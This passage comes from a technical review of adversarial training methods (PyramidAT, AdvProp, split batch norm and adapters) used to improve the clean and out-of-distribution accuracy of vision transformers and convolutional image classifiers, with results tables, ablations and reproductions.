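All 1,024 pixels in the same large square also gain 40, and all 256 in the same medium square lose 10. The final change of 3 applies only to this pixel. If all three levels reached their upper limits, the pixel would gain 186, bringing it to 306, and the outer clip would reduce it to 255. A clipping value of 6 in PyramidAT therefore allows much larger changes than a radius of 6 in an ordinary attack.

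Projected gradient descent adjusts the three levels together. The gradient for a shared value is the sum of the gradients for all the pixels in its square, times the multiplier, so the attack shifts the whole square's colour in the direction that raises the loss overall. Chiang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) point out in *Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance* that the multipliers also speed up changes at the coarse levels, since a step of a given size moves the pixels 20 times as far at scale 32 as at scale 1.

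The main test network, ViT-B/16, cuts its input into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The medium squares line up exactly with these patches, so at that level the attack tints each patch a single colour.

### Random targets and matched dropout

The attack must not leak the correct label to the network. Kurakin and colleagues had found that multi-step attacks didn't cause this leaking, presumably because their results are less predictable. Herrmann and colleagues nonetheless saw strong leaking in ViTs, which did better on perturbed images than on clean ones when the attack raised the loss for the true label. They switched to a multi-step random-target attack, which doesn't use the true label. The random target may not be essential for every training setup, since Rebuffi and colleagues later improved ViT-B/16's clean accuracy with a two-step untargeted attack and separate classification tokens for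 clean and perturbed images.

Dropout and stochastic depth raise another difficulty. Standard ViT training uses both, here at a rate of 0.1, so each update on clean images trains only a random part of the network. Adversarial training usually turns them off for the attack and the adversarial loss, so adversarial images train the full network, which is also the one used at test time. Herrmann and colleagues argue that this favours accuracy on adversarial images and lowers accuracy on clean ones.

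Their remedy is to use the same random configuration throughout a training step. Let M(θ) be the network with one particular choice of dropped values and skipped layers. The attack works against M(θ), and training then minimizes

$$L(M(\theta), \tilde{x}, y) + \lambda\, L(M(\theta), x_{adv}, y)$$

plus the usual penalty on large weights, where λ sets the weight of the adversarial term. The next step draws a new configuration.

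This detail decides whether clean accuracy rises or falls. The table shows ViT-B/16 with matched dropout and with none in the adversarial part.

| Training | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C (mCE, lower is better) | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.92% | 17.48% | 52.46 | 38.24% | 29.08% |
| PixelAT, matched | 80.42% | 19.15% | 47.68 | 45.39% | 34.40% |
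| PixelAT, no adversarial dropout | 79.35% | 15.27% | 51.45 | 47.83% | 35.77% |
| PyramidAT, matched | 81.71% | 22.99% | 44.99 | 47.66% | 36.77% |
| PyramidAT, no adversarial dropout | 79.43% | 14.13% | 54.70 | 52.34% | 40.25% |

Without matching, PyramidAT lost 2.28 points of clean accuracy and ended 0.49 below ordinary training. PixelAT also fell below ordinary training. But both did better on renditions and sketches, so removing dropout traded accuracy on ordinary photographs for accuracy on drawn or painted images. Kurakin and colleagues had seen a small effect in the same direction when they switched off dropout, label smoothing or both in Inception v3, which lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 0.5 points on clean images and raised it by 1 to 1.5 points on adversarial ones.

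The comparison changes two things at once, since the matched networks apply dropout to adversarial images and use the same random configuration for clean and adversarial images. The first change alone might explain the result. Testing that would require a network that applies dropout to adversarial images at the same rate but draws a separate random configuration for them.

### Clean accuracy of ViT-B/16

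The baseline is a ViT-B/16 with 86 million parameters, trained with the recipe of Steiner and colleagues, which includes RandAugment, dropout and stochastic depth. It reached 79.92% accuracy, about 7 points more than a plain ViT-B/16 at 72.82%. Herrmann and colleagues compared the methods in three settings. In the first, they trained and tested at 224 by 224 pixels. In the second, they fine-tuned those networks on clean images at 384 by 384. In the third, they pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, which has about 14 million images in 21,000 classes, and fine-tuned on clean ImageNet-1K images at 512 by 512.

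| Setting | Ordinary training | PixelAT | PyramidAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K, 224 pixels | 79.92% | 80.42% (+0.50) | 81.71% (+1.79) |
| ImageNet-1K, 384 pixels | 81.44% | 82.24% (+0.80) | 83.26% (+1.82) |
| ImageNet-21K, then 1K at 512 pixels | 84.42% | 84.82% (+0.40) | 85.35% (+0.93) |

The 1.82-point gain in the abstract was measured at 384 pixels. At 224 pixels, PyramidAT classified about 895 more of the 50,000 images correctly and reduced the error rate by 9%, twice the relative reduction that AdvProp achieved on EfficientNet-B7. This gain is more than six times the standard error, which is about 0.28 points by the cautious estimate used above for AdvProp, so the choice of test images cannot explain it. PixelAT's gain of 0.50 points is less than twice the standard error, so it is much less certain, although PixelAT came out ahead in all three settings. Random perturbations of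 either shape, without an attack, changed clean accuracy at 224 pixels by at most 0.2 points.

PixelAT shares every parameter between clean and adversarial images. In the AdvProp experiments, mixed training of this kind had lowered the accuracy of all four ResNets. PixelAT's result fits the idea that shared batch statistics caused that drop, but the two sets of experiments also differ in architecture, dropout and augmentation.

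The gain halved after pre-training on ImageNet-21K. A regularizer would be expected to help less in this case, because a network trained on ten times as much data overfits less. The higher resolution and the extra round of training on clean images may also have reduced the gain.

A stronger baseline already existed for this architecture. Eleven months earlier, Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020), in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, had trained it on ImageNet-1K with a better-adapted recipe. It reached 81.8% at 224 pixels and 83.1% at 384, without adversarial examples or a teacher network. PyramidAT's 81.71% and 83.26% are almost the same. PyramidAT therefore raised a weaker recipe to about the clean accuracy of a stronger ordinary one, using several times the compute per training step. It probably would not have added 1.8 points to the stronger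 recipe, since Chiang and colleagues later measured much smaller gains on a smaller ViT with a well-tuned recipe.

### Results on other test sets

PyramidAT improved ViT-B/16 on every test set. The table gives the results at 224 pixels, and its last column shows PixelAT's gain divided by PyramidAT's. ObjectNet, which the AdvProp experiments did not include, contains photographs of objects with varied backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints.

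| Test set | Ordinary training | PixelAT | PyramidAT | PixelAT's gain as a share of PyramidAT's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 79.92% | 80.42% | 81.71% | 28% |
| ImageNet-ReaL | 85.14% | 85.78% | 86.82% | 38% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 67.49% | 68.78% | 70.82% | 39% |
| ImageNet-A | 17.48% | 19.15% | 22.99% | 30% |
| ObjectNet | 29.30% | 30.11% | 32.92% | 22% |
| ImageNet-C (mCE, lower is better) | 52.46 | 47.68 | 44.99 | 64% |
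| ImageNet-R | 38.24% | 45.39% | 47.66% | 76% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 29.08% | 34.40% | 36.77% | 69% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 11.02% | 18.28% | 19.14% | 89% |

PixelAT achieved 22% to 39% of PyramidAT's gain on unaltered photographs, including the validation set and ObjectNet, and 64% to 89% on corrupted, drawn, painted or restyled images. Small per-pixel perturbations apparently provide most of the benefit on images with unusual texture, while coarse perturbations matter more for photographs.

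PyramidAT's gain of 3.33 points on ImageNet-V2, a fresh test set, was nearly double its gain on the ImageNet validation images. If the researchers had merely tuned the method to the validation images, its advantage should have shrunk on ImageNet-V2.

These improvements remained after fine-tuning on clean images at 384 pixels. PyramidAT's lead over ordinary training on ImageNet-A grew to 10.21 points (36.41% against 26.20%), and its mCE on ImageNet-C was 47.76, compared with 58.19 for ordinary training. After pre-training on ImageNet-21K and fine-tuning without adversarial examples, PyramidAT still led by 6.67 points on ImageNet-A and 7.16 on ImageNet-Sketch.

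The abstract reports gains of 1.76 to 15.68 points on seven robustness measures, but the two ends of that range come from different settings. The 1.76-point gain is on ImageNet-ReaL at 384 pixels. The 15.68-point figure matches the difference on ImageNet-R between a network tuned for that test set (53.92%) and the ordinary baseline at 224 pixels (38.24%). When both networks use the same settings, the gain on ImageNet-R is 9.42 points at 224 pixels and 8.53 at 384.

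The 53.92% was one of three records for networks trained without extra data. The others were an mCE of 41.42 on ImageNet-C, down from 42.50 for the best earlier result in the comparison, and 41.04% on ImageNet-Sketch, up from 39.10%. Herrmann and colleagues chose the image preprocessing, fine-tuning and dropout separately for each test set, so the results don't describe a single network. The networks without adversarial dropout had already come close to the records on renditions and sketches, but their clean accuracy was below the baseline.

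### Which scales and strengths help

Another experiment on ViT-B/16 varied the levels of the pyramid. "Patch" uses only perturbations in 16-by-16 squares, and the two-level pyramid combines these with per-pixel perturbations.

| Measure | Pixel | Patch | Two levels | Three levels | Four levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 80.42% | 81.20% | 81.65% | 81.71% | 81.66% |
| ImageNet-A | 19.15% | 21.33% | 22.79% | 22.99% | 23.21% |
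| ImageNet-C (mCE, lower is better) | 47.68 | 50.30 | 45.27 | 44.99 | 45.29 |
| ImageNet-R | 45.39% | 42.87% | 47.00% | 47.66% | 47.68% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 34.40% | 33.75% | 36.71% | 36.77% | 37.41% |

Patch perturbations alone raised clean accuracy by 1.28 points over ordinary training, more than twice the gain from pixel perturbations, but they did worse than pixel perturbations on corruptions, renditions and sketches. This supports the division between photographs and altered images in the previous table. Combining the two beat using either alone on all five measures. Adding a third level raised clean accuracy by only 0.06 points, and adding a fourth did not raise it further. Chance could easily produce differences this small, so nearly all of the benefit comes from having one coarse level and one fine one.

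Another possible explanation for PyramidAT's lead is that its perturbations are larger. Herrmann and colleagues tested this by training with pixel and pyramid attacks of increasing strength. PyramidAT did best with perturbations that were large in Euclidean distance. PixelAT did worse on both clean images and ImageNet-C once its perturbations passed a certain size. Large perturbations helped only when they had the coarse structure, as the goldfinch example suggests.

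Herrmann and colleagues also compared how the trained networks behave. They filtered random noise so that it varied either slowly across the image, like blotches, or quickly, like film grain, and added it to test images. Both kinds of adversarial training generally made the network more robust to this noise, and PyramidAT did better than PixelAT on the slowly varying kind, which resembles its own coarse perturbations. Maps of the networks' attention (the weight given to each part of the image) showed that attention was concentrated on the perceived object after PixelAT and spread more evenly over the image after PyramidAT. The researchers suggest that the narrow focus discards useful context or part of the object, which could reduce accuracy on classes that differ in small details, such as tiger sharks and great white sharks. The maps are consistent with this, but they don't establish that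 broader attention causes the higher accuracy.

### Other networks

Herrmann and colleagues repeated the comparison on ResNet-50, MLP-Mixer, Discrete ViT and ViT-Ti/16. They used AdvProp's split batch norm for ResNet-50, and trained ViT-Ti/16, a small ViT with 5.8 million parameters, with RandAugment at two strengths. *MLP-Mixer* (Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues, 2021) introduced an architecture that divides images into patches, as ViT does, but has no convolutions or attention. Its fully connected layers alternate between processing each patch separately and combining information across patches. Discrete ViT, from *Discrete Representations Strengthen Vision Transformer Robustness* (Mao, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), represents each patch by both its pixels and a discrete token.

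| Network | Ordinary training | PixelAT | PyramidAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.70% | 77.37% (+0.67) | 77.48% (+0.78) |
| MLP-Mixer | 78.27% | 77.17% (−1.10) | 79.29% (+1.02) |
| Discrete ViT | 79.88% | 80.08% (+0.20) | 80.43% (+0.55) |
| ViT-Ti/16, RandAugment strength 0.1 | 63.58% | 64.66% (+1.08) | 65.49% (+1.91) |
| ViT-Ti/16, RandAugment strength 0.4 | 64.27% | 62.78% (−1.49) | 65.61% (+1.34) |

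PyramidAT raised clean accuracy in every case, though by less than 1.79 points in all but one. On ResNet-50, where PixelAT with split batch norm is essentially AdvProp, the pyramid added only 0.11 points, too little to distinguish from chance. The ResNet is also the only one of these networks that does not split the image into patches. Coarse squares may help most when they match the patches a network takes as input, but one ResNet is weak evidence for that.

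PixelAT lowered MLP-Mixer's clean accuracy by 1.10 points and also lowered its scores on three sets of photographs, ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and ImageNet-V2. It raised accuracy on ImageNet-R from 38.51% to 44.43%. PyramidAT improved all of these scores. PyramidAT's advantage was less consistent on Discrete ViT, where PixelAT did better on ObjectNet, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and Stylized-ImageNet. On Stylized-ImageNet, PixelAT scored 22.34% and PyramidAT scored 19.14%.

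On ViT-Ti/16, the effect of PixelAT depended on the strength of the ordinary augmentation. Compared with the weaker setting, the stronger one raised accuracy by 0.69 points in ordinary training but lowered it by 1.88 points with PixelAT. Tuning the augmentation for ordinary training and then adding PixelAT would therefore have lowered accuracy by 1.49 points, whereas tuning it separately for each method would have shown a gain of 0.39, from 64.27% to 64.66%. Herrmann and colleagues attribute the loss to limited capacity, arguing that a small network already struggles to fit heavily augmented images and that pixel perturbations make the task harder. PyramidAT fits this explanation less well, because it adds much larger perturbations and still helped at both strengths. Its gain was also about as large on this network as on ViT-B/16, which is 15 times larger, whereas AdvProp's gains on EfficientNets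 grew with network size.

The main comparison on ViT-B/16 has the same issue. PixelAT used a RandAugment setting from a recipe for ordinary training and attack settings from AdvProp's work on convolutional networks, while the researchers chose PyramidAT's scales and multipliers for their own experiments. With weaker augmentation, PixelAT might close some of the 1.29-point gap at 224 pixels.

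## Experiments that isolate the cause of the gain

Researchers have removed or replaced parts of AdvProp and PyramidAT one at a time to find out which ones produce the gain. Most of these experiments concern either the separate parameters for adversarial images or the adversarial direction of the perturbations.

### Mixed training without the auxiliary batch norm

Xie and colleagues also trained their networks on clean and adversarial images with one shared set of batch norm layers. The table compares this plain mixed training with AdvProp. Both methods used five-step PGD at a radius of 4. The shared-layer figure for B5 is approximate.

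| Network | Ordinary training | Mixed training, shared layers | AdvProp | Added by the auxiliary layers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 77.3% | 76.2% | 77.1% | 0.9 |
| EfficientNet-B5 | 83.7% | 83.8% | 84.3% | 0.5 |
| EfficientNet-B6 | 84.2% | 84.5% | 84.8% | 0.3 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.5% | 85.1% | 85.2% | 0.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 73.5% | 77.1% | 3.6 |
| ResNet-101 | 78.3% | 76.5% | 78.9% | 2.4 |
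| ResNet-152 | 79.0% | 77.0% | 79.8% | 2.8 |
| ResNet-200 | 79.3% | 77.9% | 80.1% | 2.2 |

On B7, plain mixed training produced 0.6 points of the 0.7-point gain. The remaining 0.1 point is about 50 images and could easily be due to chance. On the ResNets, however, plain mixed training lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 3.2 points, and accuracy rose above the baseline only when the auxiliary layers were added.

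Xie and colleagues attribute the trend among EfficientNets to capacity, since a large network can learn to represent both kinds of image with the same layers. Even ResNet-200 lost accuracy, however, so capacity cannot be the whole explanation, and they suggest that architecture matters too. The training recipes could also explain the difference, since the EfficientNets used AutoAugment, dropout and stochastic depth, while the ResNets used an older recipe without them.

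Attack strength may also explain why earlier mixed training on ImageNet reduced accuracy, since Kurakin et al. and Kannan et al. used perturbations of up to 16. With the stronger attack that took AdvProp to 85.3% on B7, plain mixed training reached 85.0%, a gap that is wider than before but still small.

The auxiliary layers made more difference on the harder test sets.

| Network and training | ImageNet-C (mCE, lower is better) | ImageNet-A | Stylized-ImageNet |
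|---|---|---|---|
| B6, ordinary | 60.6 | 34.5% | 20.9% |
| B6, mixed with shared layers | 55.8 | 37.0% | 24.7% |
| B6, AdvProp | 53.6 | 40.6% | 25.9% |
| B7, ordinary | 59.4 | 37.7% | 21.8% |
| B7, mixed with shared layers | 56.0 | 40.4% | 25.1% |
| B7, AdvProp | 52.9 | 44.7% | 26.6% |

On B7, the auxiliary batch norms accounted for 4.3 of the 7.0 points gained on ImageNet-A and 3.1 of the 6.5 on ImageNet-C, but only 1.5 of the 4.8 on Stylized-ImageNet. The reason to use them in a large EfficientNet is therefore to improve out-of-distribution accuracy.

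### The two-domain hypothesis

Cihang Xie and Alan Yuille set out the usual argument for separate layers in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*. It rests on what they call the two-domain hypothesis, that clean and adversarial images come from different distributions. Earlier work had shown that adversarial images produce noisier patterns inside a network and that a classifier can learn to tell them from clean ones. Xie and Yuille added a plot of the running statistics for 20 randomly chosen channels of a ResNet-152 with separate layers. The two sets differed clearly, with larger means and variances for adversarial images.

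Separating the layers also made the network much more robust. When clean and adversarial images shared layers, the network classified 20.9% of images correctly under a 2,000-step attack. With separate layers it reached 38.3%, close to the 39.2% from pure adversarial training. The evidence on clean accuracy was weaker. With its main layers, the same network reached 79.3% on clean images, 0.4 points above ordinary training.

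Xie and colleagues tested AdvProp networks for a mismatch between clean and adversarial images by running clean validation images through the auxiliary batch-norm layers instead of the main ones. Accuracy fell by 3.4 points on B0 (from 77.1% to 73.7%), 2.8 on B4 and 1.9 on B7 (from 85.2% to 83.3%). They concluded that larger networks represent clean and adversarial images more similarly, which would explain why B7 barely needs separate layers. But the test swaps the learned scale and offset along with the batch statistics, so either could account for the drop.

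### Batch statistics or learned parameters

The two-domain hypothesis concerns the batch statistics. Three teams have tested these separately from the learned scale and offset, and all three found that the scale and offset matter more.

The earliest test used no adversarial examples. In *Does Data Augmentation Benefit from Split BatchNorms?*, Merchant, Zoph and Cubuk (2020) trained a wide ResNet on two versions of each CIFAR-10 batch. The main batch norm layers processed lightly augmented images, and the auxiliary ones processed images that RandAugment had heavily distorted. Clean accuracy was 96.1% when both versions shared all batch norm layers. It was still 96.1% when only the statistics were separate, and 96.3% when the scale and offset were separate too. These are averages of ten runs, but the difference is small.

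Rebuffi and colleagues did the reverse on ImageNet, training a ResNet-50 with shared batch statistics but a separate scale and offset for clean and adversarial images. Its accuracy under attack was just over 34%, matching a network with fully separate normalization layers, whereas the accuracy of a fully shared network fell almost to zero by the end of training. They also tried layer norm and group norm, which don't use batch statistics and so should have worked without separate parameters if mixed statistics were the problem. Both failed under attack when clean and adversarial images shared the scale and offset, but worked when each kind had its own.

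Xie and Yuille had reported that group norm solves the problem. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute their different result to their use of a stronger, untargeted attack. All their networks with separate parameters also had high clean accuracy, but Rebuffi and colleagues contrast the shared and separate designs on robust accuracy.

The clearest figures for clean accuracy come from CIFAR-10. In *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-18 on clean images and 10-step PGD examples, with every combination of shared and separate batch-norm statistics and parameters. Where a network had two sets of either, the table gives clean accuracy with the clean set and accuracy under attack with the adversarial set. The attack is AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks.

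| Batch statistics | Scale and offset | Clean, ε = 8 | Clean, ε = 16 | Under attack, ε = 8 | Under attack, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Shared | 88.06% | 93.70% | 7.03% | 0.48% |
| Separate | Shared | 89.22% | 86.35% | 42.96% | 10.64% |
| Shared | Separate | 94.74% | 94.30% | 44.63% | 23.43% |
| Separate | Separate | 94.91% | 94.18% | 46.19% | 23.14% |

A separate scale and offset gave nearly the full benefit for both clean accuracy and robustness. Separate statistics alone helped robustness, especially at the smaller radius, but raised clean accuracy by only 1.16 points at radius 8 and lowered it by 7.35 points at radius 16. A ResNet-18 trained on clean images alone reached 94.0%, so most of the gain in clean accuracy in this table is accuracy that had been lost by sharing parameters.

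A separate scale could help with, for example, a channel that responds to the fine texture of feathers. This channel helps the network recognize a goldfinch in a clean photograph, but a small perturbation can easily make its response misleading. The clean loss is therefore lower when the channel's scale is large, and the adversarial loss is lower when it is near zero. A single scale has to be a compromise, but with two, the main layers can keep the channel and the auxiliary layers can suppress it, even when both use the same mean and variance.

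Zhang and colleagues also found a flaw in the plot that had supported the two-domain hypothesis. The scale and offset of one layer change the inputs to the next, so two sets of layers can have different statistics even when they process identical images. When they computed the statistics for clean and adversarial images with the same scale and offset, the two were nearly the same. They also found that an attack can ruin a network's predictions without moving its batch statistics very far. In a network trained only on clean images, adversarial perturbations shifted the statistics about as much as random noise of the same size did, but the noise lowered accuracy from 94.0% to 86.6%, while the perturbations lowered it to zero.

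They instead propose the two-task hypothesis that mixed training combines clean accuracy and robustness, and that each task needs some parameters of its own. To test this, they kept a single set of batch norm layers and gave the network two final classification layers, one for each kind of image. At radius 16, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 0.48% to 16.50%, but clean accuracy was 91.43%, compared with 93.70% for the fully shared network. They then tried a different remedy, an extra loss term that pulls the outputs for the clean and adversarial versions of an image together, much as TRADES does. This raised accuracy under attack to 23.60% and cut clean accuracy to 68.86%. Both results support the hypothesis as an explanation of robustness, but not as an explanation of AdvProp's gain on clean images.

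### Adapters in vision transformers

Rebuffi and colleagues treated the auxiliary layers as an adapter, a small set of parameters used for only one type of input while the rest of the network is shared. To find out how small the adapter could be, they trained ViT-B/16 on ImageNet several times, keeping a different part of the network separate each time. They used a two-step untargeted attack at a radius of 4 and a well-tuned training recipe.

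| Training | Extra parameters | Clean accuracy | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 82.64% | |
| Mixed, fully shared | none | 82.37% | −0.27 |
| Mixed, two classification tokens | 768 | 83.56% | +0.92 |
| Mixed, two sets of layer norm scales and offsets | 38,000 | 83.63% | +0.99 |
| Mixed, two positional embeddings | 151,000 | 83.65% | +1.01 |
| Mixed, two patch embedders | 591,000 | 83.51% | +0.87 |

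A patch embedder turns image patches into tokens, and a positional embedding tells the network where each patch lies. All four adapters produced similar gains, too close to rank. Using two classification tokens added only 768 parameters to a network of 86 million, and that was enough to produce the gain. This version of the network makes its final prediction from the average of the image tokens, without using the classification token directly. The extra token can therefore affect the prediction only by switching the network between two ways of processing the image.

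The gain of 0.92 points in clean accuracy is more than three times the standard error, by the cautious measure used earlier. The fully shared network's loss of 0.27 points could be chance. Adapters had a much larger effect on robust accuracy. With any of the four adapters, the network's adversarial mode classified about 50% of images correctly under a 40-step attack, compared with none for the fully shared network.

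Increasing the adversarial loss's share of the total loss from zero also improved accuracy in both modes, up to a share of 60%, where clean accuracy reached 83.76%. The 0.20-point gain over equal weighting could be due to chance, but the steady rise is further evidence that the adversarial images themselves contribute to the clean gain.

Adapters are not always necessary. Herrmann and colleagues trained a ViT-B/16 that shared every parameter, and it still gained from both PixelAT and PyramidAT. PyramidAT also beat ordinary training when Rebuffi and colleagues trained a fully shared network. The original experiments by Herrmann and colleagues differed from those in the table in several ways, including a random-target attack, matched dropout and a baseline almost 3 points weaker, so it's hard to say which difference made sharing harmless.

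Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that single-step attacks failed to improve clean accuracy, even with two tokens, because the network learned to defeat them and the training examples were no longer difficult. The same could have happened in their fully shared network, which also ended with no robustness. They leave a theoretical explanation of why 768 parameters matter so much to future work.

### Whether the perturbations must be adversarial

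Adversarial training also adds a second, altered copy of every image, and the extra copy might help regardless of how it is altered. Herrmann and colleagues tested this on ViT-B/16 by replacing the attack with random perturbations of the same two shapes. The 384-pixel results are from models fine-tuned at that resolution, and the other columns are for 224 pixels.

| Training | Clean accuracy, 224 pixels | Clean accuracy, 384 pixels | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
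|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.92% | 81.44% | 17.48% | 38.24% |
| Random pixel noise | 79.72% (−0.20) | 81.32% (−0.12) | 17.81% | 39.01% |
| Random pyramid noise | 80.06% (+0.14) | 81.42% (−0.02) | 19.15% | 39.78% |
| PixelAT | 80.42% (+0.50) | 82.24% (+0.80) | 19.15% | 45.39% |
| PyramidAT | 81.71% (+1.79) | 83.26% (+1.82) | 22.99% | 47.66% |

Random noise had no detectable effect on clean accuracy, so the direction of the perturbation accounts for nearly all of PyramidAT's gain. Random pyramid noise helped as much as PixelAT on the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A, but it achieved only a small part of PixelAT's or PyramidAT's improvement on renditions.

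A single perturbation shared by all images can also improve accuracy. Chiang and colleagues trained a smaller vision transformer, ViT-S/16, with one pyramid-shaped pattern that they added to every image and updated throughout training to raise the average loss. With weak ordinary augmentation, the shared pattern improved clean accuracy by up to 1.97 points, from 72.90% to 74.87%, while perturbations computed for each image improved it by at most 1.90 points. The shared pattern was a much weaker attack, raising the network's error rate far less during training, so clean accuracy can apparently improve without a strong attack.

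With strong ordinary augmentation, the shared pattern raised accuracy by only 0.44 points, from 79.84% to 80.28%, and chance could explain much of that. In the same setting, training without the clean loss gave accuracy 1.76 points lower than ordinary training, and a shared pattern without the pyramid structure lowered accuracy at every radius tested, by up to 0.21 points.

Separate batch norm layers can improve accuracy without adversarial examples. On ImageNet, Merchant and colleagues passed RandAugment images through the auxiliary layers and lightly augmented images through the main layers. The light augmentation included Cutout, which masks a square of each image. ResNet-50 reached 77.9%, compared with 77.6% for RandAugment alone and 76.3% for standard augmentation. Part of AdvProp's benefit on ResNets could therefore be a general effect of separating strongly altered images from ordinary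 ones.

On CIFAR-10 they compared several kinds of image in the auxiliary layers, always with Cutout in the main ones:

| Images in the auxiliary layers | Single set of layers, these images only | Separate layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 93.2% | 95.2% |
| Adversarial perturbations | 94.7% | 95.2% |
| AugMix | 94.8% | 95.7% |
| RandAugment | 95.8% | 96.3% |

AugMix blends several altered versions of an image. Adversarial perturbations did no better here than Gaussian noise, and both were only 0.3 points above a network trained with Cutout alone, at 94.9%. Training on two RandAugment copies per step gave the same 95.8% as training on one, so the gain from RandAugment did not come from the additional images.

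Merchant and colleagues also tried completely unaugmented images in the main layers, which should have produced the statistics closest to those of the test set. Accuracy was 1.6 points lower than with RandAugment alone, so matching the test set's statistics more closely was not enough to improve accuracy. They suspect that the network overfitted to the unaugmented images.

*Easy Batch Normalization* (Asadulaev, Panfilov and Filchenkov, 2022) challenges the need for adversarial examples most directly, by reversing the attack. It changes the pixels to lower the loss for the correct label, which makes an image easier to classify, and puts these easy examples through the auxiliary layers. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 reached 93.81% accuracy with easy examples, compared with 93.62% for a version of AdvProp with single-step attacks. ResNet-50 reached 94.62% and 94.55%, respectively. On FashionMNIST,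 a set of small clothing images, accuracy was 0.05 points higher with easy examples for both networks.

These averages over three runs give no reason to prefer adversarial examples to easy ones on small datasets. But the comparison has no ordinary baseline, so it doesn't show whether either method helped. The ImageNet results of Herrmann and colleagues are better evidence that adversarial perturbations have an effect of their own, at least on vision transformers, because they include both an ordinary baseline and random controls.

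### Proposed explanations

One explanation for the gain is that adversarial training makes a network rely more on shape and less on texture. Herrmann and colleagues found some visual support for this. When they attacked an ordinary ViT, the perturbation looked mostly like fine texture, but the pixel-level perturbation against a PyramidAT network showed parts of the object, such as a dog's legs and back.

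Greater reliance on shape may well explain the gains on restyled images, but it does not reliably raise accuracy on ordinary photographs. PixelAT raised MLP-Mixer's accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet from 10.08% to 15.31% but lowered its clean accuracy. Rebuffi and colleagues tested their ViTs on images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. The ViTs scored 30.47% after ordinary training, 39.77% after mixed training with two tokens and 59.45% after pure adversarial training. The last relied most on shape and had the lowest clean accuracy, 76.88%.

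The spatial frequency of the perturbation cannot be the main cause of the gain. Low frequencies are gradual changes across an image, such as broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies are fine detail. Herrmann and colleagues found that random pixel noise spreads evenly over all frequencies, while adversarial pixel perturbations concentrate in the lower ones and adversarial pyramid perturbations in even lower ones. But random pyramid noise is also mostly low-frequency, and it hardly changed clean accuracy.

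Merchant and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. They removed high frequencies from 500 CIFAR-10 test images and measured how much detail each network needed to reach its best accuracy. The RandAugment network relied on lower frequencies than a network trained without augmentation, and the network with separate layers fell between them. Merchant and colleagues suggest that the network with separate layers was more accurate than the RandAugment network because it made better use of high frequencies. A single explanation based on low frequencies would be hard to reconcile with both studies.

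Flat minima offer a more mathematical explanation. Training ends at weights where the loss is low. If the loss stays low when the weights shift slightly, the minimum is flat, and many researchers associate flat minima with better performance on new data. Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, connect this to augmentation. For a network f with weights θ, a small change δ to the image x and a small change Δ to the weights affect the output approximately as follows:

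$$f(x+\delta;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta) + J_x\,\delta, \qquad f(x;\theta+\Delta) \approx f(x;\theta) + J_\theta\,\Delta$$

J_x and J_θ are the derivatives of the network's output with respect to the pixels and the weights. When J_x δ equals J_θ Δ, changing the image by δ has the same effect as changing the weights by Δ. A network that does well on every image close to a training image should therefore tolerate small changes to its weights. Yoo and Yoon use this to argue that augmentation leads to flatter minima, from which they derive a tighter bound on the error when the data shifts.

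The argument requires the augmentation to produce every image within some distance of the original with nonzero probability. AdvProp and PyramidAT may not meet this condition, because an attack moves images in particular directions. The theorem also compares the least flat perfect solution with and without augmentation, so it doesn't determine which solution training will find. Yoo and Yoon tested AugMix, RandAugment and three other augmentations, but not AdvProp or PyramidAT.

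Chiang and colleagues plotted how the loss changes around the final weights of ViT-S/16 trained with PyramidAT. PyramidAT had reached a sharper minimum than ordinary training but was more accurate. Their shared pattern left the sharpness about the same and gave the highest accuracy of the three. These plots cover one architecture and only a few directions in a space of millions of weights, but they are direct evidence against flatness as the cause of PyramidAT's gain.

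The same work weakens Herrmann and colleagues' proposal, based on their attention maps of ViT-B/16, that PyramidAT helps by spreading attention over more of the image. In the maps for ViT-S/16, PyramidAT produced sparse attention, and the network trained with the shared pattern had attention much like the baseline's, yet both were more accurate than the baseline.

Regularization, the explanation that Kurakin and colleagues suggested before either method existed, fits more of the results. AdvProp's gains grew with network size, and PyramidAT's gain halved after pre-training on a much larger dataset. In Chiang and colleagues' experiments, strong ordinary augmentation reduced the best gain of per-image pyramid perturbations from 1.90 points to 0.35. These results would be expected if adversarial examples mainly prevent overfitting and other methods can prevent some of the same overfitting.

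Adversarial examples are not interchangeable with every other regularizer. Herrmann and colleagues found that CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, raised the accuracy of a plain ViT-B/16 from 72.82% to 75.49% but added nothing once the recipe included RandAugment, whereas PyramidAT still improved that recipe. Reduced overfitting also seems unlikely to explain PyramidAT's gains on a network as small as ViT-Ti/16.

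## Whether other teams obtained the same gains

Several teams have retrained networks with AdvProp or PyramidAT, usually to compare the method with one of their own. Their results reproduced AdvProp's gain on ResNet-50. PyramidAT also raised clean accuracy for other teams, but when the ordinary training recipe was strong, the gain was much smaller than the original 1.79 points.

### AdvProp on ResNet-50

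| Team | Attack steps | Ordinary training | AdvProp | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues (original) | 5 | 76.7% | 77.1% | +0.4 |
| Mei and colleagues | 5 | 76.2% | 77.0% | +0.8 |
| Mei and colleagues | 1 | 76.2% | 77.5% | +1.3 |
| Herrmann and colleagues | 5 | 76.70% | 77.37% | +0.67 |

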